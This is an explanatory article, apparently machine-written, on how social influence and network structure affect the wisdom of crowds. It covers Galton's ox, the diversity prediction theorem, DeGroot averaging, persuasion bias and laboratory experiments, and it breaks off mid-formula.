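# The wisdom of crowds when social ties change

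## What is the wisdom of crowds, and what do social ties change?

The wisdom of crowds is the finding that a combined answer, such as the average of many people's guesses, is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses. The usual explanation is that people err in different directions, so averaging their guesses partly cancels the errors. This explanation is simplest when people answer separately, but outside a laboratory they seldom do. They hear from colleagues, relatives and strangers online before making up their minds, and they gain and drop contacts over time. Researchers in statistics, psychology, economics and network science therefore study whether a crowd stays accurate once its members listen to one another, and whether it matters who listens to whom.

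### Galton's ox

The standard example of the wisdom of crowds comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) describes a competition there in which visitors paid sixpence for a card and wrote down how much a fat ox would weigh as dressed meat. The best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards, discarded thirteen as defective or illegible, and ranked the remaining 787. He thought they were excellent material because the fee kept out jokers and the judgments were "uninfluenced by oratory and the like".

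The median, or middle, guess was 1,207 pounds, which was 9 pounds (0.8 per cent) more than the ox weighed. Galton preferred the median on political grounds, because a majority of the entrants would have voted down any other figure as too high or too low. He gave the mean, 1,197 pounds, only three weeks later in a letter to *Nature* (Galton, 1907), after a reader had estimated it from his table.

The published figures contain errors. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's working papers and found that the true median was 1,208 pounds and the true weight 1,197. The median was therefore 11 pounds off, and the mean was exactly right. One entrant had guessed 1,197, so the mean did as well as the winner and better than the other 786 people. Going by Galton's table, only about one entrant in nine came as close as the median.

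The ox story is a single case, and people retell it because it came out so neatly. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), a study of language models as forecasters, cites recent analyses of professional forecasts in which a simple mean or median often did only modestly better than a forecaster picked at random. Douven adds that selective attention to striking successes may explain part of the reputation of the wisdom of crowds.

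Galton's entrants also may not have been fully independent. F. H. Perry-Coste, a reader in Cornwall, objected that most people who enter such competitions are butchers and farmers, and that many of them enter often, compare notes afterwards and correct their later guesses. Galton replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts, but admitted that he had no facts to test this. If Perry-Coste was right, the founding example of an independent crowd included people who had learned from one another in earlier competitions, though they may not have discussed this particular ox.

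### Two conditions for a wise crowd

Textbook accounts of the wisdom of crowds require two conditions. First, the members' errors must not be positively correlated, so when one person guesses too high, the others must be no more likely than usual to do the same. Second, the members must have no shared bias, so that their errors centre on zero. Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020) state both conditions in *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds* and say that they rarely hold in practice.

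A formula in Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, a set of lecture slides by the social scientist Scott Page, shows what each condition contributes. For a crowd of n people,

expected squared error of the average = B² + V/n + ((n − 1)/n) × C

where B is the members' average bias, V is the average variance of their errors, and C is the average covariance between the errors of two members, which is zero if the errors are uncorrelated. Only the middle term shrinks towards nothing as the crowd grows. If everybody tends to guess 30 pounds too high, then so does the average, whether the crowd has three members or three million. Negative covariance helps, which is why the textbook condition rules out only the positive kind.

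Even a weak correlation between people's errors makes the crowd's average much less accurate. If 787 unbiased people make errors with a standard deviation of 62 pounds, about the spread of Galton's cards, and those errors are uncorrelated, their average will typically miss by about 2 pounds. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, it will typically miss by about 20. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on combining unreliable problem solvers, expresses this loss as an effective crowd size, n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), where γ is the correlation between two members. The paper derives the formula for majority votes, but the algebra is the same for averages. At γ = 0.1, a thousand members are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and adding more can never raise the effective size above ten.

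People who have never met may still not be independent, because they can share training, methods or blind spots. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises a current version of this worry, that forecasters who all consult the same few AI models will make the same mistakes even if they never talk to each other. Conversation is another source of correlated error. Unlike most other sources, it can also give people new information, so its net effect on a crowd is hard to predict.

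### The diversity prediction theorem

The formula above describes what to expect on average, over many possible crowds. Another result concerns a single set of answers to a single question and needs no assumptions about independence or bias. Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem. Write x₁, …, xₙ for the answers, m for their mean and θ for the truth. Then

(m − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)²

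In words, the collective squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity, where diversity means the variance of the answers around their own mean. The proof takes two lines. Split each person's error into two parts, xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − m) + (m − θ), then square it and average over the group:

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)² + 2(m − θ) × (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m) + (m − θ)²

= (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)² + (m − θ)²

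The middle term vanishes because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. Moving the diversity to the other side gives the theorem.

Galton's cards make an extreme case. Wallis reports a standard deviation of 61.9 pounds, so the diversity is 61.9², or about 3,830. The mean was right to the pound, so the average individual squared error was also about 3,830, and subtracting one from the other leaves nothing. (Page's slides use the same example with a diversity of 2,955.4. That would need a standard deviation of about 54 pounds, which does not fit the figure in Wallis.)

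As a smaller example of what can happen when people talk, suppose the true value is 100 and three people answer 70, 90 and 110. After hearing one another's answers, they revise them to 80, 90 and 94.

| | Answers | Mean | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Collective squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70, 90, 110 | 90 | 366.7 | 266.7 | 100 |
| After | 80, 90, 94 | 88 | 178.7 | 34.7 | 144 |

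Two of the three people are now closer to the truth and nobody is further away, yet the crowd's mean estimate has got worse. Individual squared error fell by 188 but diversity fell by 232, so the squared error of the mean rose by 44. Measured as plain distance from the truth, the average member's error drops from 16.7 to 12, while the error of the mean rises from 10 to 12. The mean is now no better than the average member because all three people are on the same side of the truth, so their errors no longer cancel.

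In *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision-making in online social networks*, Burton, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) use the theorem to explain why experiments have found that social influence sometimes helps groups and sometimes harms them. Hearing others helps the group when it reduces individual error more than it reduces diversity, and harms the group when it reduces diversity more.

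The theorem is an identity, true of any list of numbers, though people often read more into it. It does not follow that a group can improve its average by adding diversity. If the first set of answers is spread out to 60, 90 and 120, diversity rises from 267 to 600, but average individual squared error rises by the same amount and the mean stays at 90. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), a philosophical essay, also notes that more diversity can often mean a greater average distance from the truth. Douven therefore reserves the term "error-pattern diversity" for weakly correlated errors, which a spread of estimates alone does not guarantee.

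The theorem also does not imply that crowds are wise in the sense of beating most of their members. Suppose three people answer 100, 100 and 130, and the truth is 100. The mean is 110, and its squared error of 100 is below the members' average squared error of 300, as the theorem guarantees. But the crowd still did worse than two of its three members, who were exactly right.

The subtraction doesn't work with unsquared distances. In the first set of answers, the average error is 16.7 and the average distance from the mean is 13.3. Subtracting gives 3.3, but the mean is 10 away from the truth. The 2023 essay explains that the identity holds for one family of error measures, the Bregman divergences, of which squared error is the best known.

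### Who sees whom, and who counts

In the example, the person who began at 70 moved up by 10, and the person who began at 110 moved down by 16. If the first had moved up by 16 and the second down by 10, the revised answers would have been 86, 90 and 100. Their diversity would have been the same 34.7, but the mean would have been 92 and the collective squared error 64, down from the original 100. So the change in collective error depends on who moves further as well as on how much diversity is lost.

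A tie is a link through which one person sees another's belief. It may run in only one direction, as when readers know a columnist's opinions but the columnist knows hardly any of theirs. Together, the ties make up the communication network, which shows who sees whose beliefs. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) distinguish this from the influence network, which shows how much each person's belief affects each of the others'. They say the two networks can differ because some people are more persuasive, through status or argument, and some are more stubborn. Stubborn people are influential because they keep their beliefs while everybody else's change.

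The three people in the example all see each other, so their communication network is perfectly even, but their influence network is uneven. A person's self-weight is how far they keep their own first answer after seeing the answers of others. Almaatouq and colleagues measure it by dividing the distance between a person's final answer and the neighbours' average by the distance between the person's first answer and that average. A self-weight of 1 means that the person ignored the neighbours, and 0 means that the person adopted their average. The person at 70 saw neighbours averaging 100 and moved to 80, a self-weight of 0.67. The person at 110 saw neighbours averaging 80 and moved to 94, a self-weight of 0.47. The person at 90 saw neighbours averaging 90 and had no reason to move, but if their self-weight was one half, the first answer of 70 supplies about 39 per cent of the new average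 and the first answer of 110 only 29 per cent. These shares are called influence weights. The group's average got worse because the person at 70, who started furthest from the truth, moved less than the person at 110 and so had more influence on it.

The influence network of a larger group is easier to write as a table. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026) describe the standard version, a "trust matrix" with one row for each person, in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*. Each row lists the weights that person puts on every member's opinion, including their own, and these weights add up to one. People give zero weight to anyone they cannot see, so the communication network determines which entries must be zero but not the other weights. If people apply the same table in every round, the result is the DeGroot model of how beliefs spread.

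Centralization is the degree to which ties or influence are concentrated on a few people. To measure the concentration of ties, Almaatouq and colleagues add up the gaps in follower count between the most-followed member and everyone else, then divide by the largest total possible for a group of that size. The score is 0 when everyone has equally many followers and 1 for a star, in which everyone watches one person. Becker and colleagues measure the concentration of influence with the Gini coefficient, which is commonly used for income inequality. A group can score zero on the first measure and well above zero on the second. A common example is an informal meeting in which everyone can hear everyone but one person does most of the persuading.

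### How networks change

A static network keeps the same ties throughout. In a dynamic network, people make and break ties while they are still forming their beliefs, and replacing one tie with another is called rewiring. Almaatouq and colleagues tested both kinds. In their static groups, each of twelve participants kept the same three neighbours for twenty estimation rounds. In the dynamic groups, participants could choose up to three neighbours anew after each round. The researchers also varied the feedback, which is the information people get after each task about how accurate the answers were. Some participants saw no scores, some saw only their own, and some saw everybody's.

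Influence can change even when ties stay the same. *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq, 2018) simulated groups of three in which everyone always hears everyone. After each discussion, each member put a little more weight on any colleague who had done clearly better than they had, and a little less on any who had not. The best weights depended on the mix of skills. With two good estimators and one poor one, the group did best when the good ones gave each other a modest weight of about 0.2 and ignored the poor one, while the poor one gave each of them a weight of about 0.7.

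The effect of changing ties depends largely on why people change them. People may choose by accuracy, keeping neighbours who have been right and dropping those who have been wrong. To do this they need feedback or a substitute such as reputation. If the three people in the example learn that the true value was 100, the obvious one to drop is the person who said 70, and the other two will then count for more on the next question. People who choose this way assume that the same neighbours will do well again, which can be wrong if the questions change or the first result was luck.

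People may also choose neighbours who agree with them. The tendency to have ties with people who are similar, or who agree, is called homophily. Without feedback, the person who said 70 might well keep the neighbour at 90 and drop the one at 110, and so lose the only neighbour on the other side of the truth. To that person, this can feel the same as choosing by accuracy. Almaatouq and colleagues point out that someone who is confident of being right can be equally confident that a neighbour who disagrees is wrong, and may cut the tie for that reason. How well cutting ties this way works depends on whether confident people tend to be correct.

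An algorithm can also choose who communicates with whom, instead of the members. Burton and colleagues call such programmable rules "rewiring algorithms" and designed three that need no knowledge of the truth. One ignores people's answers and pairs them so that nobody meets the same partner twice. The other two use the answers, which are estimates of a probability. If the group's mean is below one half, one of these two shows the lowest estimate to the three people with the highest, to pull in the outliers. Burton and colleagues note that social media companies already shape who hears whom through their recommender systems, generally to earn revenue, without aiming to make anyone's beliefs more accurate.

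## How do beliefs combine when people listen to the same neighbours again and again?

If people's neighbours and their trust in each one stay the same in every round, simple algebra gives the belief they will end up with and how much each person contributed to it. The standard tool is the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. It leaves out feedback and rewiring, so it shows the effect of repeated listening alone.

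### The DeGroot model

Write p(t) for the list of everybody's beliefs after t rounds, and T for the trust matrix, in which each row holds one person's weights. Then

p(t+1) = Tp(t)

A person's next belief is a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' current beliefs. Multiplying the person's row of weights by the current beliefs gives this average.

For example, a manager (person 1) has two assistants (persons 2 and 3) who never talk to each other. The manager puts a weight of 0.8 on their own belief and 0.1 on each assistant's. Each assistant puts 0.5 on their own belief and 0.5 on the manager's.

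| | Weight on person 1 | Weight on person 2 | Weight on person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Person 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose that the true value is 100 and that the three start at 130, 90 and 80, so their mean is exactly right.

| Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 130 | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| 1 | 121 | 110 | 105 | 112 |
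| 2 | 118.3 | 115.5 | 113 | 115.6 |
| 3 | 117.5 | 116.9 | 115.7 | 116.7 |
| In the end | 117.1 | 117.1 | 117.1 | 117.1 |

The manager's first guess was the worst of the three, and it pulls the other two up. The members' average distance from the truth still falls slightly, from 20 to 17. But the group's mean, which was exactly right at first, is now 17 too high.

The final belief is a weighted average of the initial ones because an average of averages is still an average. Applying T twice is the same as applying one combined table, T², whose second row is 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05. So after two rounds, person 2's belief is 65 per cent the manager's first guess, 30 per cent person 2's own and 5 per cent person 3's, although persons 2 and 3 have never spoken. With more rounds, the rows of the combined table grow more alike, until each is 0.714, 0.143 and 0.143. These are the influence weights, and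 applying them to 130, 90 and 80 gives 117.

A quicker way to find the influence weights is to solve for them directly. A person's weight is the sum of the weights of everyone who listens to them, each multiplied by the attention that listener pays them. (In matrix notation s = sT, so s is a left eigenvector of T.) Person 2 receives a tenth of the manager's attention and half of their own, so s₂ = 0.1s₁ + 0.5s₂, which makes s₂ one-fifth of s₁. The same is true of person 3. The three weights must add up to one, so they are 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7. By this definition, influential people are those whom other influential people trust. Google's PageRank ranks web pages on a similar principle.

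In some networks, beliefs never settle. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, give the example of two people who each replace their own belief with the other's, and so swap beliefs forever. If a chain of ties leads from everyone to everyone else, the whole group will come to agree as long as at least one person keeps some weight on their own belief. Without such chains, two groups that ignore each other can settle on different beliefs.

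If the same three people start at 100, 60 and 80, their mean is 80 and they end at about 91. This time listening cuts the group's error from 20 to 9, because the manager happened to be right. But these weights make the final belief depend mostly on the manager, which reduces accuracy on average if the manager is no better informed than the assistants. If their errors are independent and unbiased with variance v, the expected squared error of the final belief is v times the sum of the squared influence weights, or 0.55v here, compared with 0.33v for the simple mean. The weights would be ideal only if the manager's errors had one-fifth the variance of each assistant's.

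### When a large crowd gets it right

In the same formula, the influence weights add up to one, so the sum of their squares can never exceed the largest weight. If the largest weight shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows, the expected squared error of the final belief therefore does too. But if one person always keeps at least a tenth of the influence, that person's mistake adds at least v/100 to the expected squared error, however many others join.

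This reasoning underlies the main theorem in Golub and Jackson. A growing crowd of DeGroot averagers converges to the truth if and only if the influence weight of its most influential member goes to zero. The theorem assumes that initial beliefs are independent and centre on the truth, because no arrangement of ties can remove a shared bias. It also applies in the limit where beliefs settle first and the crowd then grows without end, so the sum of squared weights is more informative for a committee of twelve.

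When all ties run both ways and people weight everyone they see equally, a person's influence is their number of ties divided by the total for the whole group. In a star of 1,000 people where everyone also counts themselves as a tie, the person in the centre has 1,000 ties and everyone else has two. The centre therefore holds 1,000/2,998 of the influence, or about a third, and adding more people to the edge leaves that share almost unchanged. If instead nobody may have more than ten ties, nobody in a connected group of 1,000 can hold more than 1 per cent. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021), a mathematical paper on a variant of the model, notes that such a cap is enough to satisfy the condition.

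A crowd is more likely to miss the truth when attention runs one way. Suppose that everyone in a country gives at least 5 per cent of their attention to the same ten columnists. Together, the columnists will then hold nearly 5 per cent of the influence or more, whether the country has a thousand inhabitants or a billion. If they listen only to one another, they will hold all of it. Golub and Jackson prove more generally that a crowd cannot converge to the truth if it contains a group of limited size to which everyone outside gives some minimum of attention, directly or through others.

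Quick agreement is no evidence of accuracy. If everyone adopts one person's belief, the crowd agrees after a single round but has copied that person's error. Agreement is just as quick when everyone weights everyone equally, and the crowd then settles on the mean. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* finds another way timing can matter. When naive people each act once, in order, the ordering creates an imbalance that keeps them from learning correctly in most natural networks.

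### Counting the same source twice

In the example, an assistant who starts at 90 hears 130 from the manager and moves to 110. In the next round the assistant hears 121 and treats it as new information. But 121 is a weighted average in which the 130 the assistant has already heard counts for four-fifths and the assistant's own 90 for a tenth. The manager's first guess makes up 50 per cent of the assistant's belief after one round, 65 per cent after two and 71 per cent in the end. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". It gives well-connected people more influence than their accuracy justifies.

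Bayesian updating, which follows the rules of probability, avoids counting the same information more than once. If errors are independent and normally distributed, a Bayesian weights each belief by its precision, the inverse of its error variance. The first round of DeGroot averaging can be Bayesian if the weights match how precise people think one another's beliefs are. Later rounds are not, because the beliefs people hear by then contain some of the same information.

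Suppose the manager and the assistants are Bayesians who know who talks to whom and that all three are equally reliable. After one round, the manager, who has heard everybody, estimates 100, and the assistants estimate 110 and 105. In the second round, the assistants recognise that the manager's estimate already reflects everything they know, so they adopt it. If the starting estimates were 100, 60 and 80, the same Bayesians would settle on 80, while DeGroot averagers would reach 91. Bayesian updating is more accurate on average, but a cruder rule can be more accurate when it happens to give more weight to the person with the best estimate.

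Averaging reaches the Bayesian answer only in special networks. If people are equally reliable, the network must be balanced, meaning that the attention each person receives, including their own, adds up to one. In the example, the manager receives 1.8 and each assistant 0.6, so the network is far from balanced. Golub and Jackson argue that a large crowd does not need perfect balance, because it can get very close to the truth without making the best use of its information.

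Bayesian updating is also harder, because in all but the smallest networks a person must work out who could have heard what from whom in each round. In the model of *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), where people can adapt the weights they give their neighbours rather than keep them fixed, a person's influence depends much more on the quality of their information than on their number of neighbours.

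Experiments suggest that many people count sources twice. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) asked students in Bonn to estimate a number from four messages. In one task the number was 10, and four computers drew the independent signals 12, 9, 10 and 0. The control group saw those signals. The other group saw the 12, followed by its average with each of the other three signals, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew exactly how the messages were made and could have recovered the originals, since 10.5 is halfway between 12 and 9. Both groups therefore had the same information, and the mean of the original signals is 7.75. Taking the second group's messages at face value gives a mean of 9.88.

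The median answers were 8 in the control group and 9.1 in the group with overlapping messages. Across ten such tasks, the two groups differed significantly in nine, always in the direction expected from double counting. On Enke and Zimmermann's scale from 0 (no neglect of the overlap) to 1 (complete neglect), the median participant scored 0.68 when the messages overlapped and 0.05 in the control group. Most people scored close to 0 or close to 1. Tripling the payments made people think for longer but did not change the bias.

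The cause seems to be a failure to notice the overlap, since people could do the arithmetic. With only two computers and one averaged message, the median fell to 0.00, and most participants answered correctly when they had to deal with both kinds of message in turn. Real networks are usually larger than the harder version of this task and do not come with instructions, so double counting may well be more common outside the laboratory. (In the task above, by luck, the people who neglected the overlap came closer to the true value of 10.)

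Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, tested the repeated-averaging model on groups of four. Each participant received one noisy signal about a number, saw a map of the network, and then sent estimates along fixed ties for sixteen rounds. In a circle, where the model predicts equal influence, the estimated weights were close to equal. In an uneven network, they were close to the unequal weights the model predicts. The model predicted nearly twice as much influence for person 4 as for person 3, although each had two listeners besides themselves, because one of person 4's listeners was person 1, whom everybody heard.

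In an earlier experiment, *Influential listeners*, Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012) found, by contrast, that people also gain influence by listening to many others. This makes some sense, because a person who hears more should know more. But when Brandts and colleagues ran that experiment's uneven network with their own procedure, they again got weights closer to the averaging model's.

| Percentage of influence | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
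|---|---|---|---|---|
| First uneven network, prediction | 38 | 7 | 19 | 36 |
| First uneven network, Brandts and colleagues | 36 | 7 | 22 | 34 |
| Second uneven network, prediction | 42 | 10 | 16 | 32 |
| Second uneven network, Corazzini and colleagues | 27 | 20 | 22 | 31 |
| Second uneven network, Brandts and colleagues | 46 | 3 | 21 | 29 |

The rerun makes the averaging model more credible, but it does not explain why the same network gave such different weights the first time. The samples were also small, with sixteen groups in the first uneven network and nineteen in the second.

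### Staying attached to a first belief

Estimates in these experiments drew closer together, but no group of four in the first two networks finished with identical answers. The DeGroot model predicts that disagreement in a connected group eventually disappears. Even someone who gives their own belief a weight of 0.99 will drift to the consensus, because that weight applies to their current belief, which has already moved a little.

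The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen changed the model so that people stay partly attached to where they began. In their version,

pᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ × (person i's weighted average of current beliefs) + (1 − aᵢ) × pᵢ(0)

where aᵢ is person i's openness to influence, between 0 and 1. At 1 the rule is the DeGroot model, and at 0 the person never moves.

If the manager and both assistants have an openness of one half and start at 130, 90 and 80, they settle at about 125, 102 and 95. They never agree, but their mean is 107, much closer to the truth than the DeGroot model's 117. The manager's share of the group's mean drops from 71 to 49 per cent. Stubbornness helps the group here because the assistants are stubborn too, so their low guesses keep offsetting the manager's high one. If the manager had an openness of 0 and the assistants were fully open, all three would end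 at 130.

### Do people average at all?

In both the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models, people blend the beliefs they hear. Denton and colleagues quote the view that experiments heavily favour DeGroot averaging over Bayesian updating as a description of what people do. But Bayesian updating requires difficult reasoning, so averaging could describe people better and still be wrong. *Opinion dynamics*, a review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), lists several other mechanisms, including moving away from other people's opinions and favouring opinions similar to one's own.

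Denton and colleagues tested a different idea, that people move towards clusters of similar answers. If nine people say 100 and one says 0, the mean is 90, which nobody proposed. An observer might reasonably ignore the outlier and say 100. If five say 100 and five say 0, the observer might choose one of those answers and would be unlikely to say 50.

Their model, which builds on earlier work by Heinrich Mora and colleagues, scores each answer by how isolated it is. The score, called k-dispersal, is the sum of the distances from an answer to its k nearest answers. For example, if k is 2 and someone sees the answers 0.20, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.90, then 0.20 has a score of 1.24 (0.60 + 0.64) and 0.84 has a score of 0.10 (0.04 + 0.06).

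| Answer | Distances to the two nearest answers | Dispersal | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 + 0.64 | 1.24 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04 + 0.10 | 0.14 | 31% |
| 0.84 | 0.04 + 0.06 | 0.10 | 34% |
| 0.90 | 0.06 + 0.10 | 0.16 | 30% |

An observer who sees n answers adopts any given one with probability (1 + d × g)/n. The term g is positive for answers with below-average dispersal and negative for those with above-average dispersal, and d is the strength of conformity, which is 0.8 in the table. People copy at random when d = 0 and prefer isolated answers when d is negative. The model also adds the observer's own answer to the list with an extra weight, α, and adds some random error to the adopted answer. An observer with no prior opinion who averaged the four answers equally would say 0.685, which falls in the gap between the outlier and the cluster.

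The data came from the experiment by Almaatouq and colleagues, in which people estimated correlations in scatter plots, saw up to three other answers and could then revise their own. Denton and colleagues fitted each model to the odd-numbered rounds and tested it on the even-numbered ones, with nearly 10,000 revisions in each half. For each revision, they measured the probability density a model assigned to the answer the person chose. They added random error to the DeGroot models, since a model that predicts a single exact number would almost always be wrong.

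The DeGroot model fit one participant's revision better than the conformity model did, but fit another's worse. The first participant guessed 0.63, saw guesses of 0.14, 0.30 and 0.58, and changed to 0.45. Averaging these guesses, with double weight on the participant's own, predicts 0.456. The probability density at the revised guess was 9.3 under the DeGroot model and 0.7 under the conformity model. The second participant guessed 0.14, saw 0.05, 0.35 and 0.75, and changed to 0.10. The same averaging predicts 0.286, and the density at 0.10 was below 0.0007 under the DeGroot model and 3.6 under the conformity model.

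Denton and colleagues compared the models over thousands of such cases by summarising the densities in a single number, and the result depends partly on which summary they used. When they summed the logarithms of the densities, the conformity model fitted significantly better in all five conditions where people saw others' answers. This held even when they gave it no more adjustable parameters than the DeGroot models, and when they left out every case in which someone had kept their first answer. When they used the mean, the conformity model fitted better in almost every comparison. When they used the median, the results were mixed, with or without the unrevised answers, and the conformity model fitted consistently better only after they removed participants who generally revised very little.

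Taking the logarithm heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something a person did, as averaging did in the second case above. The median is not sensitive to such failures and reflects how well a model does on a typical revision. So the evidence that the conformity model avoids bad misses is stronger than the evidence that it describes the typical revision better.

The estimated strength of conformity, d, is also less stable than the overall fit. Under the logarithmic measure, d was positive in all five conditions, as the theory requires. Under the other two measures, the best-fitting weight on a person's own answer was often very large, and in those cases d turned negative. People in the conformity model adopt a single answer instead of blending several, as they would under averaging, and they also favour clustered answers. The first difference alone may explain part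 of the model's success.

People gave their own answers a lot of weight under either kind of model. By the logarithmic measure, they gave their own answer roughly three times as much weight as any other person's, or more. They gave it the least weight when they could choose their neighbours and see everybody's accuracy.

If people do follow clusters, nobody has a fixed influence weight, because each person's influence depends on whether others happen to have given similar answers. Someone with many listeners and an isolated opinion may influence hardly anyone. Golub and Jackson's theorem does not cover such a crowd. In simulations by Denton and colleagues, 100 people each sampled three others for 1,000 rounds. Averaging quickly brought opinions together, while conformity kept them more polarized and often moved the population's average towards one end of the scale sooner.

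In a further simulation, the truth was 0.9, the average first belief was about 0.49, and people dropped neighbours less accurate than themselves and added more accurate ones. As in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, everyone stayed tied to their first belief, so the average stayed below 0.9 under every rule. The average ended further from the truth under conformity than under averaging. Denton and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect it is linked to the greater polarization. In the simulations, a person's own belief had a weight of 2, which is lower than all the values that best fitted the experiment by the logarithmic measure, so the gap between the two rules may differ in size among real people.

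## Does hearing other people's answers make a group less accurate?

The simplest way to test this is to fix whose answers each person can see, so that nobody can switch from a poor neighbour to a better one. People answer a question alone, see some information about other people's answers, and then answer again. The average member usually becomes more accurate, but the group's average answer can improve, get worse or hardly change. Researchers have spent more than a decade working out why.

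### The Zurich experiment

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes a laboratory experiment with 144 students at ETH Zurich, run in twelve sessions of twelve. Sitting in separate cubicles, the students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and learned the correct answer only after the fifth. An answer within 10 per cent of the correct one earned 1.40 Swiss francs, less accurate answers earned less or nothing, and nobody could earn more by agreeing with the others or by beating them.

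In each session, the students answered two questions in each of three conditions, which gave 24 sets of group answers per condition. In the control condition, they saw only their own answers. In another, they saw the average of the group's twelve previous answers. In the third, they saw everybody's answers from all earlier rounds.

Most first answers were too low, and a few were enormously too high.

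| First answers | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Length of the Swiss-Italian border (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| Murders in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Assaults in 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

The ordinary (arithmetic) mean was closer to the truth than individual first answers in only 21 per cent of cases. Lorenz and colleagues therefore took logarithms of the answers, which amounts to judging a group by its geometric mean. (The geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 is 100, while the arithmetic mean is 505.) On the logarithmic scale, the group's mean was closer than the individual answers in 77 per cent of cases, so the students were a wise crowd.

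When students saw other people's answers, the diversity of their answers fell sharply, but collective error did not fall significantly. Lorenz and colleagues call this the social influence effect. They also ranked the twelve answers and scored how close the truth lay to the middle, from 6 if it fell between the sixth and seventh answers to 0 if it fell outside the range. Seeing other answers lowered this score by about one point and made the students more confident. A government that consults a panel whose members have already shared their estimates might therefore get a narrow range of confident answers, with the truth near its edge or outside it.

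The paper's title overstates its main result. Collective error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average, and a footnote explains why. The arithmetic mean was far above the truth and the geometric mean somewhat below it, so showing students the arithmetic mean pulled their answers up, which happened to be the right direction. The diversity prediction theorem also implies that if diversity falls and collective error stays the same, average individual error must fall. Farrell's later reanalysis of the data confirmed that the students became more accurate on average. But outside observers were worse off, because they could no longer tell from the spread of answers how uncertain the group ought to be.

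Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015) write in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* that the Zurich result surprised them, because earlier work had found that showing people statistics or arguments from the previous round improved accuracy.

### Equal ties and a central person

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment in 2017. Becker's doctoral thesis, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), describes it in detail. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online and ran thirteen trials, each with one decentralized and one centralized network of 40 people. In the decentralized networks, everyone had the same number of ties. In the centralized networks, one randomly chosen person had many more ties than anyone else. Eight control groups of 40 people saw no one else's answers.

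Everyone answered each question three times. Between rounds, people in the networks saw the average answer of their direct neighbours but learned nothing about the network's shape, so they could not tell which of the two kinds of network they were in. In some trials, people estimated counts, such as the number of candies in a jar, which tend to produce a long tail of high answers. In others, they estimated percentages, such as the share of people in a photograph wearing hats, and these answers had no systematic skew.

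| Change from first to third answer | Decentralized | Centralized | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers (standard deviation) | −43% | −42% | −3% |
| Error of the group's mean | −10% | No reliable change | No significant change |
| Error of the group's median | −12% | No reliable change | No significant change |

In the decentralized networks, average individual error also fell by 23 per cent, compared with 3 per cent among the controls, so most of the gain came from seeing other people's answers and little from reconsidering. Diversity fell about as much as the Zurich experiment would suggest, but here the group's mean became more accurate.

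The centralized networks showed no reliable change overall because some groups became more accurate and others less. The error of the group's mean fell by 43 per cent when the central person's first answer was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and rose by 19 per cent when it was on the other side. The further the central person's answer was from the mean, the further the mean moved towards it, with a correlation of 0.92. The researchers had picked the central person at random, so whether a group improved depended on chance.

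Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement like the one in the decentralized networks, and supports this with simulations based on the Zurich data. This is a plausible explanation for the null result, but it does not show that the Zurich groups would have improved in a larger sample.

### Why accurate people gain influence

If everyone has equal influence, the DeGroot model predicts that people will converge on the mean of their original answers. In Becker's decentralized networks, everyone had the same number of ties, but the mean still moved towards the truth. This can happen if accurate people give more weight to their own answers, because people who revise less have more influence on the group's mean.

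Suppose the truth is 100 and two people answer 70 and 110. If the person at 70 moves 20 towards the other and the person at 110 moves only 5, they end at 90 and 105, and their mean rises from 90 to 97.5.

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, give a formula for this shift:

change in the group's mean = s × c × r

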